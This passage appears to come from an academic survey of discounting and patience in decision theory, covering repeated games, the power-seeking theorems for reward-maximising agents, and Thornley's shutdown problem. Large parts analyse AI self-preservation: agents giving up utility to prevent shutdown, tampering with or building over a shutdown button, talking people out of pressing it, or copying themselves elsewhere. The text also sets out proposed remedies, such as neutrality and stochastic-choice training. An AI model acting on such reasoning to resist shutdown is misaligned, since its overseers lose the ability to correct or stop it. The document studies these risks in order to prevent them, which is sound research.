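Pitis proves that an ordinary reward function, which depends only on the current state and action, cannot in general combine objectives with different discount factors. Like Pitis's earlier derivation of variable discount factors, the proof assumes that preferences satisfy the expected utility axioms and dynamic consistency. It also assumes that if two options rank equally under every objective, they rank equally in the combined ranking. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the combined value must be a sum w₁V₁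 + w₂V₂ with fixed weights.

Suppose a change of plan raises V₁, measured from the next step on, by 1 and leaves V₂ unchanged. Today's V₁ then rises by γ₁, so today's combined value rises by w₁γ₁. But the combined value at the next step rises by w₁, and discounting this by the combined factor γ gives w₁γ. The two amounts are equal only if γ = γ₁. The same reasoning for V₂ requires γ = γ₂, and γ cannot satisfy both conditions if the two objectives have different discount factors.

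The agent can avoid endless delay by letting its weights depend on history. After each step, it multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor. After a day of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Another day of play followed by work is then worth 2.68, against 2.70 for starting work at once, so the agent keeps to its plan. It needs to remember only one extra number for each objective. An agent that is unsure of its chance of surviving each step already does something similar. After each step it survives, it multiplies its credence in each possible chance by that chance, then rescales the credences to sum to 1.

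Pitis's axioms don't determine the combined discount factor. In the example it can be 1, because the falling weights do the discounting instead. So an agent may not be patient even if its formula has a discount factor of 1.

With this solution, the preferences of the first step determine all later ones. Pitis thinks this gives one moment too much influence, and suggests "historical discounting", which blends the inherited weights with fresh ones at each step. In a version of the example, the agent's tastes gradually shift towards playing once every ten days. If it keeps only the inherited weights, it plays once and works forever, which is worth 3.200 by its original standard. If it blends 90% inherited weight with 10% fresh weight, it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day. The agent is then no longer strictly consistent, but its plan is worth 3.105 by the original standard,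 only slightly less than before.

### When every plan can be improved

Pitis's agent puts off work because its weights restart each day. An agent that weights all steps equally doesn't have this problem, but it can still delay forever. Suppose it faces the reward from Lattimore and Hutter's waiting problem, which is worth t/(t + 1) if taken at step t. Without discounting, the agent always does better by waiting one more step, but if it always waits, it gets nothing.

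No best plan exists here. The plans' values approach 1, but no plan reaches it. Every plan has a finite total, so a better rule for comparing infinite totals would not help. An agent that is content to come within 0.01 of the limit can take the prize at step 99, but its utility function does not determine how large a shortfall to accept.

With discounting, there is a best step, which is step 3 at γ = 0.9 and step 31 at γ = 0.999. A 10% risk of ending at each step has the same effect as γ = 0.9. If the agent thinks it may face no risk at all, a best step still exists as long as it puts the probability of no risk below about 78%. Above that, some later step is always better.

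An example from an online discussion combines endless delay with infinite totals. A Go player intends to play in a coffee shop forever, gaining 1 unit for each win and losing 1 for each loss. If he plays slowly, a game takes an hour and he wins 70% of the time. If he plays quickly, a game takes 20 minutes and he wins 60% of the time. Both strategies have an infinite expected total, but playing quickly is better by any of the undiscounted criteria because it earns an average of 0.6 units per hour, compared with 0.4 for playing slowly.

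The local professional also offers lessons. A week of lessons costs 50 units, keeps him away from the coffee shop for that week, and turns 1% of his losses into wins. If he plays for 40 hours a week, the first week of lessons costs him 74 units in all and brings in 0.96 more each week, so it pays for itself in about 77 weeks. The second week of lessons brings in slightly less and costs slightly more, but its gain also lasts forever. If he doesn't discount, one more week of lessons is always worth it, so he keeps taking lessons, never plays another game and loses 50 units every week.

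Each lesson trades a finite loss for a lasting gain, so according to the long-run argument the player should take each one. But the argument applies only when the total loss is finite, and an endless series of lessons has an infinite total loss. The argument also provides no reason to stop after any particular lesson.

A risk of death can supply a discount factor. If the player has a 5% chance of dying each year and no pure time preference, he should take 183 weeks of lessons and then play for the rest of his life, winning about 94% of his games. If he also thinks he has a 1% chance of living forever, each further lesson again has an infinite expected gain, so he keeps taking lessons and never goes back to the coffee shop to play.

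## Results that hold as the discount factor approaches one

Many theorems about patient agents avoid infinite totals by using the ordinary discounted sum with γ below 1. They show that some behaviour is best, or at least possible, whenever γ is close enough to 1, though how close usually depends on the problem. The best-known of these theorems is a game theory result about cooperation. People who expect artificial agents to seek power often cite a more recent group of theorems about agents that keep their options open.

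### Cooperation in a repeated game

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives one player's utility.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

A player gets more utility by defecting, whatever the other player does. In a single game, both players therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

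If the game repeats forever, the threat of retaliation can make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects at every later step. A player who keeps cooperating gets 3 at every step, which is worth 3/(1 − γ). A player who defects gets 5 once and 1 at every later step, which is worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good when

3 ≥ 5(1 − γ) + γ

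which means that γ must be at least 1/2.

This is a small example of the trade in the long-run argument, since the player gives up 2 units now to get 2 more at every later step. The more a player can gain by defecting, the more patient it must be for cooperation to be worthwhile. If defecting against a cooperator gave 103 units instead of 5, γ would have to be at least about 0.98.

The game must also have no known end. If both players know that it stops after 1,000 rounds, they have nothing to lose by defecting in the last round. Since they will both defect then, they have nothing to lose by defecting in round 999 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. They will therefore defect throughout, even if they give all 1,000 rounds equal weight. If the game continues after each round with a fixed probability, that probability acts as a discount factor, and a probability of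 1/2 is enough to sustain cooperation.

### The folk theorem

The folk theorem extends this reasoning to other games and patterns of play. It got its name because game theorists knew a version of it in the 1950s, before anyone had published it.

A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff that the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 1, because a player can always defect. A set of payoffs is feasible if the players can reach it by mixing the outcomes of the single game. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

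In one common form, the theorem covers any feasible payoffs that give every player more than their minmax payoff. If γ is close enough to 1, the repeated game has an equilibrium whose average payoffs are as close to these as we like.

To prove the folk theorem, we have the players follow a pattern of play that produces the chosen payoffs. If anyone deviates, the others hold that player to the minmax payoff from then on. Suppose a player's chosen payoff exceeds the minmax payoff by ε per step. Deviating lowers that player's later utility by about εγ/(1 − γ). This loss grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so it eventually exceeds any one-off gain from deviating.

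The theorem shows that cooperation can be an equilibrium, but it isn't the only one. Defecting at every step is also an equilibrium, at every discount factor, because cooperating with someone who always defects only lowers a player's payoff. Other equilibria favor one player. Suppose the players alternate between both cooperating and a step in which only the first player defects. The first player averages 4 and the second averages 1.5. If any departure from this pattern leads to permanent defection, which would be worse even for the second player, neither player gains by departing once γ is at least about 0.84.

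The economist Franklin Fisher made a similar complaint about applying the theorem to competition between a few large firms. An economist can't use the theorem to predict what the firms will do without also knowing what each firm expects of the others, and patience doesn't determine those expectations.

### Players who do not discount

Whether players with γ = 1 behave like players with γ very close to 1 depends on how they compare endless streams of utility.

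| How players compare streams | Payoffs an equilibrium can sustain | Patience required |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | above the minmax payoff for every player | γ above a threshold that depends on the payoffs |
| Average criterion | at or above the minmax payoff for every player | no threshold |
| Overtaking criterion | above the minmax payoff for every player, from a fixed outcome or a repeating pattern | no threshold |

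Under the average criterion, a one-off gain from defecting adds nothing to a player's long-run average, however large the gain, as long as it is finite. The players can even sustain payoffs exactly at the minmax level. Suppose they repeat a three-step pattern in which both cooperate on the first step and only the first player defects on the next two. The second player gets 3, 0, 0, 3, 0, 0 and so on, which averages 1. Permanent mutual defection would give the same average, so a player who cares only about the average has no reason to break the pattern.

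A player who uses overtaking does have a reason to break the pattern. If the second player defects when both should cooperate, that player gets 5 and then 1 at every later step. The player's total utility is then always ahead of what following the pattern would give, by 2, 3, 4, 2, 3, 4 and so on. A discounting player would also break the pattern, at every γ below 1.

The criteria also differ in how players can enforce a threat. In the prisoner's dilemma, once one player defects forever, the other does best by defecting too. In other games, punishing someone can lower the punisher's own payoff, so the punisher may prefer not to do it. Under the average criterion, players can punish for a limited time, since a finite loss doesn't affect anyone's average. Under overtaking, the loss counts, so players must also punish anyone who fails to punish. With discounting, the usual proof uses strategies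 that reward players for carrying out a punishment, which requires further conditions on the game.

### Which actions suit most goals

The power-seeking theorems concern a single agent whose goal we don't know. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) take a Markov decision process with finitely many states and ask which actions are optimal for most of the reward functions the agent might have.

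They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × expected value of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s, V(s) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get from s, and the expectation is over possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out a reward that the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front turns the rest into an average per step, so it stays finite as γ approaches 1.

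Suppose each state's reward is an independent, uniform draw from between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can stay where it is or move to a second state and stay there, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. If it can visit the second state but must come straight back, its power falls from 2/3 towards 7/12 as γ rises from 0 to 1. A very impatient agent cares only about the next step, so having to come back makes no difference to it.

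The main argument swaps rewards between states. Suppose that for every plan available after action B, a matching plan is available after action A, with different states in the same positions. A may also have extra plans with no match. If a reward function makes B better, exchanging the rewards of the matching states produces one that makes A better. Each reward function that favours B therefore has a partner that favours A, so at least as many arrangements of the rewards favour A as favour B.

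This argument doesn't need patience. Matching plans reach matching states at the same steps, so discounting affects both plans equally.

The swap fails if the larger set of options takes longer to reach, because the plans no longer match step by step. The theorems cover this case by letting γ approach 1. The steps before the agent settles down then make up a vanishing share of the total, so we can ignore the route and compare only the places where the agent could end up.

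Even as γ approaches 1, the action that leads to more power isn't always the one most likely to be optimal, because gaining power can require a detour that is worthwhile for few goals. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, but in this limit the second action is optimal with probability 2/3.

### How the patience assumption changed

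The theorems changed considerably between versions.

| Version | Result | Discount factor | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Optimal agents tend to keep access to more final states | approaching 1 | independent draws from one distribution |
| December 2020 | An action with strictly more options is more likely to be optimal | every γ between 0 and 1 | the same |
| December 2020 | An action that leads to more final states is more likely to be optimal | approaching 1 | the same |
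| Later version | Keeping more options open is optimal for most arrangements of the rewards | every γ below 1 | any distribution, with its rewards rearranged among the states |
| Later version | Agents tend to head for larger sets of final states and avoid shutdown | none; the agent maximises average reward | the same |

The 2019 version was titled *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*. "Farsighted" refers to how much an agent cares about later rewards, not how many steps ahead it can plan. An agent that can't plan far ahead might still gather resources as a rule of thumb, but the theorems assume the agent finds an optimal policy.

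The December 2020 version illustrates the patient case with a grid of eleven states, one of which represents shutdown. The agent can stay in any state forever. If the rewards are independent draws from one continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so a sufficiently patient agent avoids shutdown under 10/11 of reward functions. Turner and colleagues add that this fraction doesn't depend on how complex an action is needed to prevent shutdown. They state the result for Blackwell-optimal policies, which remain optimal at every γ close enough to 1.

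For any particular γ, the complexity of that action does matter. Suppose that avoiding shutdown takes k steps that pay nothing, after which the agent can settle in any of the other ten states. With rewards drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, avoiding shutdown is optimal with a probability of

γᵏ × 10/11

At γ = 0.99, this falls below one half once k reaches 60, and at γ = 0.999, once k reaches 598. In an online discussion of the theorems, a reader raised the same concern that a resource far enough away is worth almost nothing to an agent that discounts. The theorem for γ near 1 is still true, but we can't apply it to an agent without comparing the agent's effective horizon with the time it needs to gain power.

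The later version's result about shutdown uses average reward instead of Blackwell optimality. When rewards are drawn independently from a continuous distribution, this change makes little difference to where an agent settles, because two final states almost never tie. For other rewards, ties can be common, and a small loss of reward on the way to a final state can then determine where a Blackwell-optimal agent settles.

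An environment from the later version shows the effect. The agent can shut down permanently or enter a room on its left or right. Each room has an entry state, which the agent must pass through, and two further states. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either of the two further states forever. The environment has eight states, including the starting point and the shutdown state.

Suppose six of the states have utility 1 and the other two have utility 0. There are 28 ways to choose which two have utility 0. The table counts the cases in which just one of two actions, going right or shutting down, is optimal.

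| What the agent maximises | Going right is optimal, shutting down is not | Shutting down is optimal, going right is not |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 7 | 1 |
| Discounted sum, any γ between 0 and 1 | 6 | 7 |

The counts differ because the entry state sometimes gives a reward of 0. An agent that maximises its average reward ignores this one-off loss. A discounting agent, however patient, prefers a shutdown state that gives a reward of 1 from the start.

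In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) says that the tendency to avoid shutdown in this environment holds at every γ below 1. The swapping argument doesn't support that claim because, as he describes the environment, the agent can't stay in an entry state, so no plan in either room matches permanent shutdown step by step.

### A hub and two final states

A single choice can show how patience, options and the delay from a detour interact. One branch leads to a single permanent state. The other leads to a hub, where the agent spends one step before choosing between two permanent states. Every reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1.

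Let x be the reward of the single permanent state, h the reward of the hub, and m the larger of the two rewards beyond it. We can multiply the value of both branches by (1 − γ)/γ without changing which is better. The single state is then worth x, and the hub branch is worth

(1 − γ)h + γm

Since x is uniform between 0 and 1, the chance that it falls below any number in that range is the number itself. The hub branch is therefore better with a probability equal to its expected value. The average of h is 1/2 and the average of m is 2/3, so this probability is

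(1 − γ)/2 + 2γ/3 = 1/2 + γ/6

Turner and colleagues' December 2020 version includes an example with the same probabilities. More patience helps the hub branch, but the branch has an advantage at every γ above 0.

Now suppose the reward at the hub is always 0. The first term disappears and the probability becomes 2γ/3, which is above one half only when γ is greater than 3/4. An agent with γ = 0.5 will choose the single state two times out of three, even though the other branch has more options.

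| γ | Hub pays a random reward | Hub pays 0 | Hub pays a random reward and the agent may stay there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51.7% | 6.7% | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 58.3% | 33.3% | 62.5% |
| 0.75 | 62.5% | 50% | 68.8% |
| 0.9 | 65% | 60% | 72.5% |
| approaching 1 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 75% |

Adding more final states beyond a hub with reward 0 lowers the threshold discount factor. With n final states, the probability is γn/(n + 1). Ten final states lower the threshold to 0.55, and no number of them can lower it below 1/2.

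Even the result for a random hub depends on the distribution of rewards. Suppose each reward has an even chance of being very close to 1, and is otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. Unless γ is also very close to 1, the hub branch is optimal with probability about (15 + 3γ)/32, which exceeds one half only if γ is above 1/3. The single state has an advantage here because it requires only one reward near 1 to produce a nearly perfect stream, while the hub branch requires two.

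The last column of the table is different because the agent may stay at the hub. Staying there forever matches staying in the single state forever, so the swapping argument applies. The hub branch is then more likely to be optimal at every γ above 0 if we draw all the rewards independently from any one continuous distribution.

### Objections about the rewards

Turner and colleagues admitted in December 2020 that they could prove little without assuming independent, identically distributed rewards, because a suitably tailored distribution could make any action optimal for most goals. They suspected that power-seeking would remain common under realistic distributions. Their examples were rewarding an agent every time it cleans a room, creates a vaccine or makes coffee, none of which it can do once deactivated.

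The examples are persuasive, but each of those goals yields utility repeatedly, so staying active brings a lasting gain. An agent that wants to make one cup of coffee has a reason to avoid shutdown only until it has made the coffee.

The later version drops the assumption and considers how the rewards could be rearranged among the states. In the earlier example where the agent may stay at the hub, suppose one of the four states always gives a reward of 0 and the others give random rewards. If the single state or either of the two final states beyond the hub gives 0, the hub branch is more likely to be optimal. If the hub itself gives 0, the single state is more likely to be optimal whenever γ is below 3/4. Three of the four arrangements therefore favour the hub, as the theorem requires. But someone who knows that gaining access to more options gives no reward at first is in the fourth case,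 and should expect an agent with γ = 0.7 to choose the single state.

Thorstad's more general objection to rearrangements is that an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on the ones it would have if they were rearranged. Suppose an agent values the shutdown state at 3 and no other state above 2. Swapping its rewards could make it prefer a room to shutdown, but it would then be a different agent. Thorstad finds it most natural to read the theorems as claims about luck, meaning that an agent that accepts shutdown could easily have had other values if its designers had built or trained it slightly differently.

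Turner and colleagues say that their results apply even when we know the reward function, because the results count rearrangements of that function. This answers a technical question about probability distributions, but Thorstad asks why the rearrangements should matter to someone who wants to predict the agent that has the known function. They matter if training is about as likely to attach a given reward to one state as to another. The theorems assume nothing about training, so they can't show that this condition holds.

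Thorstad uses his Dreamland example to challenge the counting of states itself. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent can count sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room. The same theorem then implies that most arrangements of the rewards favour going there, at every discount factor.

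If we accept this conclusion, we can make an agent safe by offering it a Dreamland. One could reply that a sensible agent would value all the Dreamland states alike, but then we can no longer predict its behaviour by counting states, which the original argument about shutdown relied on. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply, and it seems right. If so, we need to know which differences between states an agent cares about before we can count its options.

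The grid example has the same problem. If we split its shutdown state into eleven permanent states with independent rewards, 11/21 of reward functions lead a very patient agent to accept shutdown, up from 1/11. Turner and colleagues expected some disagreement about the model, but argued that for γ near 1 and identically distributed rewards, no reasonable model would make accepting shutdown the usual choice. Their defence therefore needs a reason from outside the mathematics to rule out models like Dreamland as unreasonable.

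Thorstad also questions whether agents that keep their options open will harm people. In the later version, Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad points out that power in their sense means being better placed to achieve one's goals, whatever those are, and that an agent could use that power to save whales.

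### Results without a discount factor

Turner and colleagues cautioned that learned policies are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Tadepalli, extends the theorems to many other ways of making decisions. A decision-maker is retargetable if changing some setting, such as its reward function, can redirect it from one outcome to another. Any decision-maker whose choices depend only on the expected utility of outcomes is retargetable. If one set of outcomes is much larger than another, most settings direct a retargetable decision-maker towards the larger set.

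Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applies this to trained agents. To the extent that learned policies optimise the reward function used in training, they will tend to seek power for most settings of that function. This result assumes less about how well the agent chooses, but it still depends on counting settings, so Thorstad's objection to rearranging rewards applies to it too.

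Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, objects that the earlier theorems assume the agent's goal is a discounted sum of rewards attached to separate steps. He instead uses finite decision trees, in which the agent makes a series of choices and only the final outcome has a utility. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, he draws the utilities at random in a way that favours no outcome over another. He concludes that power is useful for most goals in this setting as well.

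Tarsney's model has no discount factor, but we can see what it implies about delay by describing the hub example as a decision tree. The three outcomes are the single state, the hub followed by one final state, and the hub followed by the other. Leaving ties aside, each is equally likely to be the best, so the hub branch is optimal with probability 2/3. The discounted model reaches that probability only as γ approaches 1. In this example, ignorance about the agent's goals has the same effect as patience, because random utilities that favour no outcome can't include a general preference for getting good things sooner.

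Tarsney also proves that in many situations, no measure of power that most goals favour can rank all of an agent's options, so we can't predict its choice without knowing more about what it wants. He expects better predictions for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. But if an agent discounts future utility, even absolute power may come too late to be worth pursuing.

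## Patience and resistance to shutdown

Discounting also limits what an agent will sacrifice to stay in operation. In *The shutdown problem*, Elliott Thornley (2024) proves that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to influence whether it shuts down later. The result compares degrees of patience, so it applies to agents with discount factors well below 1.

The shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when people press its shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems about why this is hard.

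### When an agent cares about the button

In the First Theorem, an agent can leave the shutdown button alone or make people more or less likely to press it, and its choice affects nothing else. The agent will try to prevent the pressing if it prefers what will happen when nobody presses the button, and try to cause it if it prefers what will happen when someone does. Among other things, the theorem assumes that the agent wants better chances of the outcomes it prefers and doesn't mind having tampered with the button.

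The Second Theorem suggests that a useful agent will usually have a preference between an outcome with an early shutdown and one with a late shutdown. Suppose an agent can discover from 0 to 5 facts before shutdown, whether it comes early or late, and prefers more facts to fewer in each case. This gives 36 pairs of an early and a late outcome. Suppose also that its preferences are transitive and complete, so that for any two options it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. If it is indifferent between an early shutdown with 3 facts and a late one with 2, it must prefer the early outcome to a late shutdown with 1 fact, and a late shutdown with 3 facts to the early outcome. Each early outcome can therefore tie with at most one late outcome, so the agent has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs.

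### The Third Theorem

Tampering with a shutdown button usually takes time, energy or other resources, so an agent might leave the button alone to save them. The Third Theorem concerns the costs an agent will accept.

Thornley describes a trajectory, the whole course of events until the agent shuts down, by its list of utilities. In (6, 2, shutdown), the agent gets 6, then 2, then shuts down. A perfectly patient agent doesn't care about the order of the utilities, so it is indifferent between (1, 0, 3, 4, shutdown) and (0, 3, 4, 1, shutdown). The theorem requires much less. Let C be the trajectory (a, i, b, j, c), where i and j are the utilities at two steps, and a, b and c are the utilities before, between and after them. The agent is minimally patient if, in at least one such case, it prefers

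C⁺ = (a, i − e, b, j + ke, c) to C, and

C to C⁻ = (a, i + e, b, j − le, c)

for some positive e and some k and l. It will give up e at the earlier step to gain ke at the later one, and will refuse an extra e at the earlier step if that costs it le later.

An agent that maximises a discounted sum meets this condition at every γ above 0. If the two steps are n apart, k and l only have to exceed 1/γⁿ. For neighbouring steps, this threshold is about 1.01 at γ = 0.99 and 2 at γ = 0.5.

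The theorem has four other premises:

- The agent's preferences are complete.
- They are transitive.
- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on which other options are available.
- It is indifferent between trajectories that have the same utility at every step and the same time of shutdown.

For the proof, let S be the trajectory (a, i, b, shutdown), which is the same as C until the agent shuts down instead of getting j. Completeness leaves three possibilities.

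1. The agent prefers C to S. Since it prefers C⁺ to C, it also prefers C⁺ to S by transitivity. It will give up e at the earlier step to avoid shutting down at the later one.
2. The agent prefers S to C. Since it prefers C to C⁻, it also prefers S to C⁻. It will forgo e at the earlier step in order to shut down at the later one.
3. The agent is indifferent between C and S. It then prefers C⁺ to S and S to C⁻, so it will pay to avoid shutdown in one comparison and to bring it about in the other.

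A more patient agent accepts smaller values of k and l, so it will give up a larger e to get a later gain ke of the same size.

In Thornley's example, an agent can discover 50 facts now and then shut down, or spend the first step preventing the shutdown and discover 101 facts at the next step. If its utility is the number of facts it discovers, discounted by γ per step, it prevents the shutdown whenever γ is above 50/101, or about 0.495. At γ = 0.9, it would give up as many as 90 facts to prevent the shutdown. Even at γ = 1, it would give up no more than 100, because it has only 101 to gain.

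The theorem leaves open whether an agent will make sacrifices to avoid shutdown or to cause it. That depends on what the agent expects to happen if it continues, and Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that a request to shut down should change those expectations. If people urgently ask an agent to stop, it has reason to think that continuing would be harmful. An agent that cares about respecting people's wishes would also mind tampering with the button after such a request, and this preference violates an assumption of the First Theorem. Thornley objects to such proposals on the grounds that nobody yet knows how to train agents that always do what we want. Thorstad replies that an agent can heed an emphatic warning even if it doesn't always do what we want. On this view, whether an agent resists shutdown depends mainly on its goals and beliefs, while its patience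 determines how much it will sacrifice.

### The price of a better chance of continuing

Suppose an agent gets 1 unit of utility at every step while it runs and nothing after it shuts down. At step 0, it can pay to raise its chance of continuing from step 1 onwards by 0.01, say from 0.50 to 0.51. If it continues, it will run forever. Its expected gain is 0.01 at every later step, so the most it will pay is

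0.01 × (γ + γ² + γ³ + ...) = 0.01γ/(1 − γ)

The last column of the table gives the price if the shutdown would instead come just before step 100.

| Discount factor γ | Most the agent will pay, shutdown before step 1 | Most the agent will pay, shutdown before step 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.000003 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 9.99 | 9.05 |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

At γ = 1, the agent would give up a million units for this one-in-a-hundred improvement. But if it also had a 1% chance of breaking down at each step, it would give up at most 0.99 units.

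Patience also increases how much utility an agent would give up to be shut down when it expects continuing to have negative utility. Suppose an agent concludes from a shutdown request that continuing has a 60% chance of losing 1 unit per step and a 40% chance of gaining 1. Continuing is then worth −0.2 per step, or a discounted total of −200 with γ = 0.999, so the agent would give up to about 2 units to raise the probability of its own shutdown by 0.01.

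Thornley considers training agents to be impatient. Suppose the agent in the original example must give up at least 1 unit to raise its chance of continuing from step 1 by 0.01. It won't do so with γ = 0.99, but it will with γ = 0.999. Impatience also makes the agent less useful. With γ = 0.99, it would refuse to give up 1 unit for work that yields 2 units a hundred steps later, because it values that return at only 0.73. With γ = 0.999, it values the return at 1.81 and does the work. An impatient agent is safe only if people can ensure that tampering requires giving up more than the agent is willing to.

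Developers could also train an agent to intrinsically dislike tampering with its shutdown button. Thornley doubts that they could be confident that this had worked. An agent that learns not to block the button might still talk people out of pressing it, or copy itself elsewhere. The aversion might also be too weak if the agent later finds an opportunity far better than any it met in training.

### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

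In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes giving up completeness. The agent would have preferences only between trajectories in which it shuts down after the same number of steps. It would prefer (0, 3, shutdown) to (1, 0, shutdown), but have no preference between either of these and (5, shutdown).

This lack of preference differs from indifference. If we improved (5, shutdown) to (6, shutdown), an indifferent agent would choose it, but Thornley's agent would still have no preference. The proof of the Third Theorem fails for this agent because C and S have different lengths, so the agent neither prefers C to S nor is indifferent between them. It prefers C⁺ to C, but transitivity does not imply that it prefers C⁺ to S.

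An agent with no preference between two options picks one at random, which suggests that it might resist shutdown at random. Thornley replies that whatever a capable agent does in the real world, every possible length of time before shutdown keeps some chance of occurring, so its actions only shift the probabilities. He argues that a competent agent won't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference between them. For example, if a wheel picks your free ice cream and you have no favourite flavour, you won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel. Thornley calls the resulting condition Neutrality, which means that the agent never gives anything up to make one length more likely than another.

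He illustrates it with an agent that cares only about making paperclips. Resisting shutdown costs it one paperclip at the first step.

| Action | Shuts down after one step | Shuts down after two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) | 1.8 |

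An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares resisting and allowing shutdown separately for each length, and allowing it yields one more paperclip at both lengths.

The agent can still make long-term investments. In another of Thornley's examples, it can earn $1 for its user at the first step, or invest and earn $3 at the second step if it is still running, which is 99% likely. Investing is better if the agent runs for two steps and worse if it runs for one, so Neutrality doesn't determine which option it chooses. Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition from further assumptions. Under this condition, the agent adds up its expected utility for each possible number of steps, ignoring how likely each number is. Taking the $1 scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

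Ignoring these probabilities can lead the agent to choose the worse option. If the investment paid only $1.50, it would score 1.5 and the agent would take the $1, although a 99% chance of $1.50 is worth more. With 100 possible lengths, from 1 step to 100, a unit at the first step counts in all of them and a unit at the last step counts in only one, so the agent can behave as if it discounted even with γ = 1 within each length. Developers can reduce this effect by training the agent to give longer trajectories more weight, but they must choose the weights in advance.

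### Objections to the proposal

An agent with incomplete preferences may be open to bad trades. Suppose it has (3, shutdown) and swaps it for (1, 1, shutdown), since it has no preference between them. It might then swap that for (2, shutdown) and end up worse off than when it began. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* argues formally that such agents need not follow a plan that is strictly worse than another available one. For example, the agent could refuse (2, shutdown) because it gave up (3, shutdown) earlier.

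But an agent that sticks to a plan may start to act as if its preferences were complete. The online essay *Why Not Subagents?* argues that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to bind or modify themselves in ways that make their preferences complete. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* worries that an agent could settle on a plan in which nobody presses the button, and then stop its operators from changing it. Neutrality partly addresses this worry. If stopping the operators leaves the agent worse off at every length and brings no other benefit, the agent prefers the same plan without that step. The worry remains if the agent can secure its plan without such a loss, or if it modifies itself and stops being neutral.

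Thornley also discusses cases in which an agent loses nothing by resisting shutdown. An agent that makes paperclips might build its factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the most convenient place. He suggests giving people several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by accident.

The case is harder if the agent treats its own survival as evidence of its power. Suppose it believes that if it resists and survives, it must be powerful enough to make 10 paperclips at the second step. Resisting then scores 0 + 10 = 10 and allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4, so the agent resists. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power. In his revised example, the agent expects to make 11 paperclips if it survives after a feeble attempt, so it prefers a feeble attempt to a serious one. The feeble attempt raises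 its chance of surviving only from 10% to 10.01%. This reply depends on the agent drawing exactly these conclusions from its survival, and the agent still tries to resist.

### Training agents to be neutral

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) tested a way to train such preferences. Their simple agents moved around a small grid and collected coins worth 1, 2 or 3. A run ended after four steps unless the agent pressed a button that added four more, which gave it time to reach the most valuable coin.

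The training reward discouraged agents from repeatedly choosing the same length. It divided the value of each coin by the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length, then multiplied the result by 0.9^(n − m), where n is the number of times the agent had already chosen that length in the current series of runs and m is the average of that number across all lengths. If an agent had chosen the long run twice and the short run never, this multiplier was 0.9 for another long run and about 1.11 for a short one. The agent couldn't tell the runs in a series apart, so it couldn't alternate between lengths. Its best policy was to choose between the two lengths at random with equal probability and collect as much as possible in either case.

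The researchers trained ten agents with this reward and ten with an ordinary one, for 131,072 runs each, with γ = 0.95. They measured neutrality on a scale from 0 (always choosing the same length) to 1 (choosing both equally often). They measured usefulness as the share of the available discounted coin value that an agent collected, given the length it chose.

| Measure | Ordinary reward | New reward |
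|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | 0.199 | 0.995 |
| Usefulness | 0.936 | 0.900 |

The agents with the ordinary reward almost always delayed the end of the run, even though they discounted future reward. A neutrality of 0.995 means a split of about 54% to 46% between the two run lengths.

In a separate test with γ = 1, the researchers stopped equalizing the rewards for the two lengths. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 when one coin was worth between a tenth and ten times as much as the other. But an agent can score 0.5 while choosing the same length 89% of the time.

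Thornley and colleagues deliberately excluded from the usefulness score what an agent loses by ending a run early, because counting that loss would reward a preference for longer runs. The neutral agents collected the coin worth 2 in short runs and the coin worth 3 in long ones, so they averaged about 2.5 before discounting when they could have had 3.

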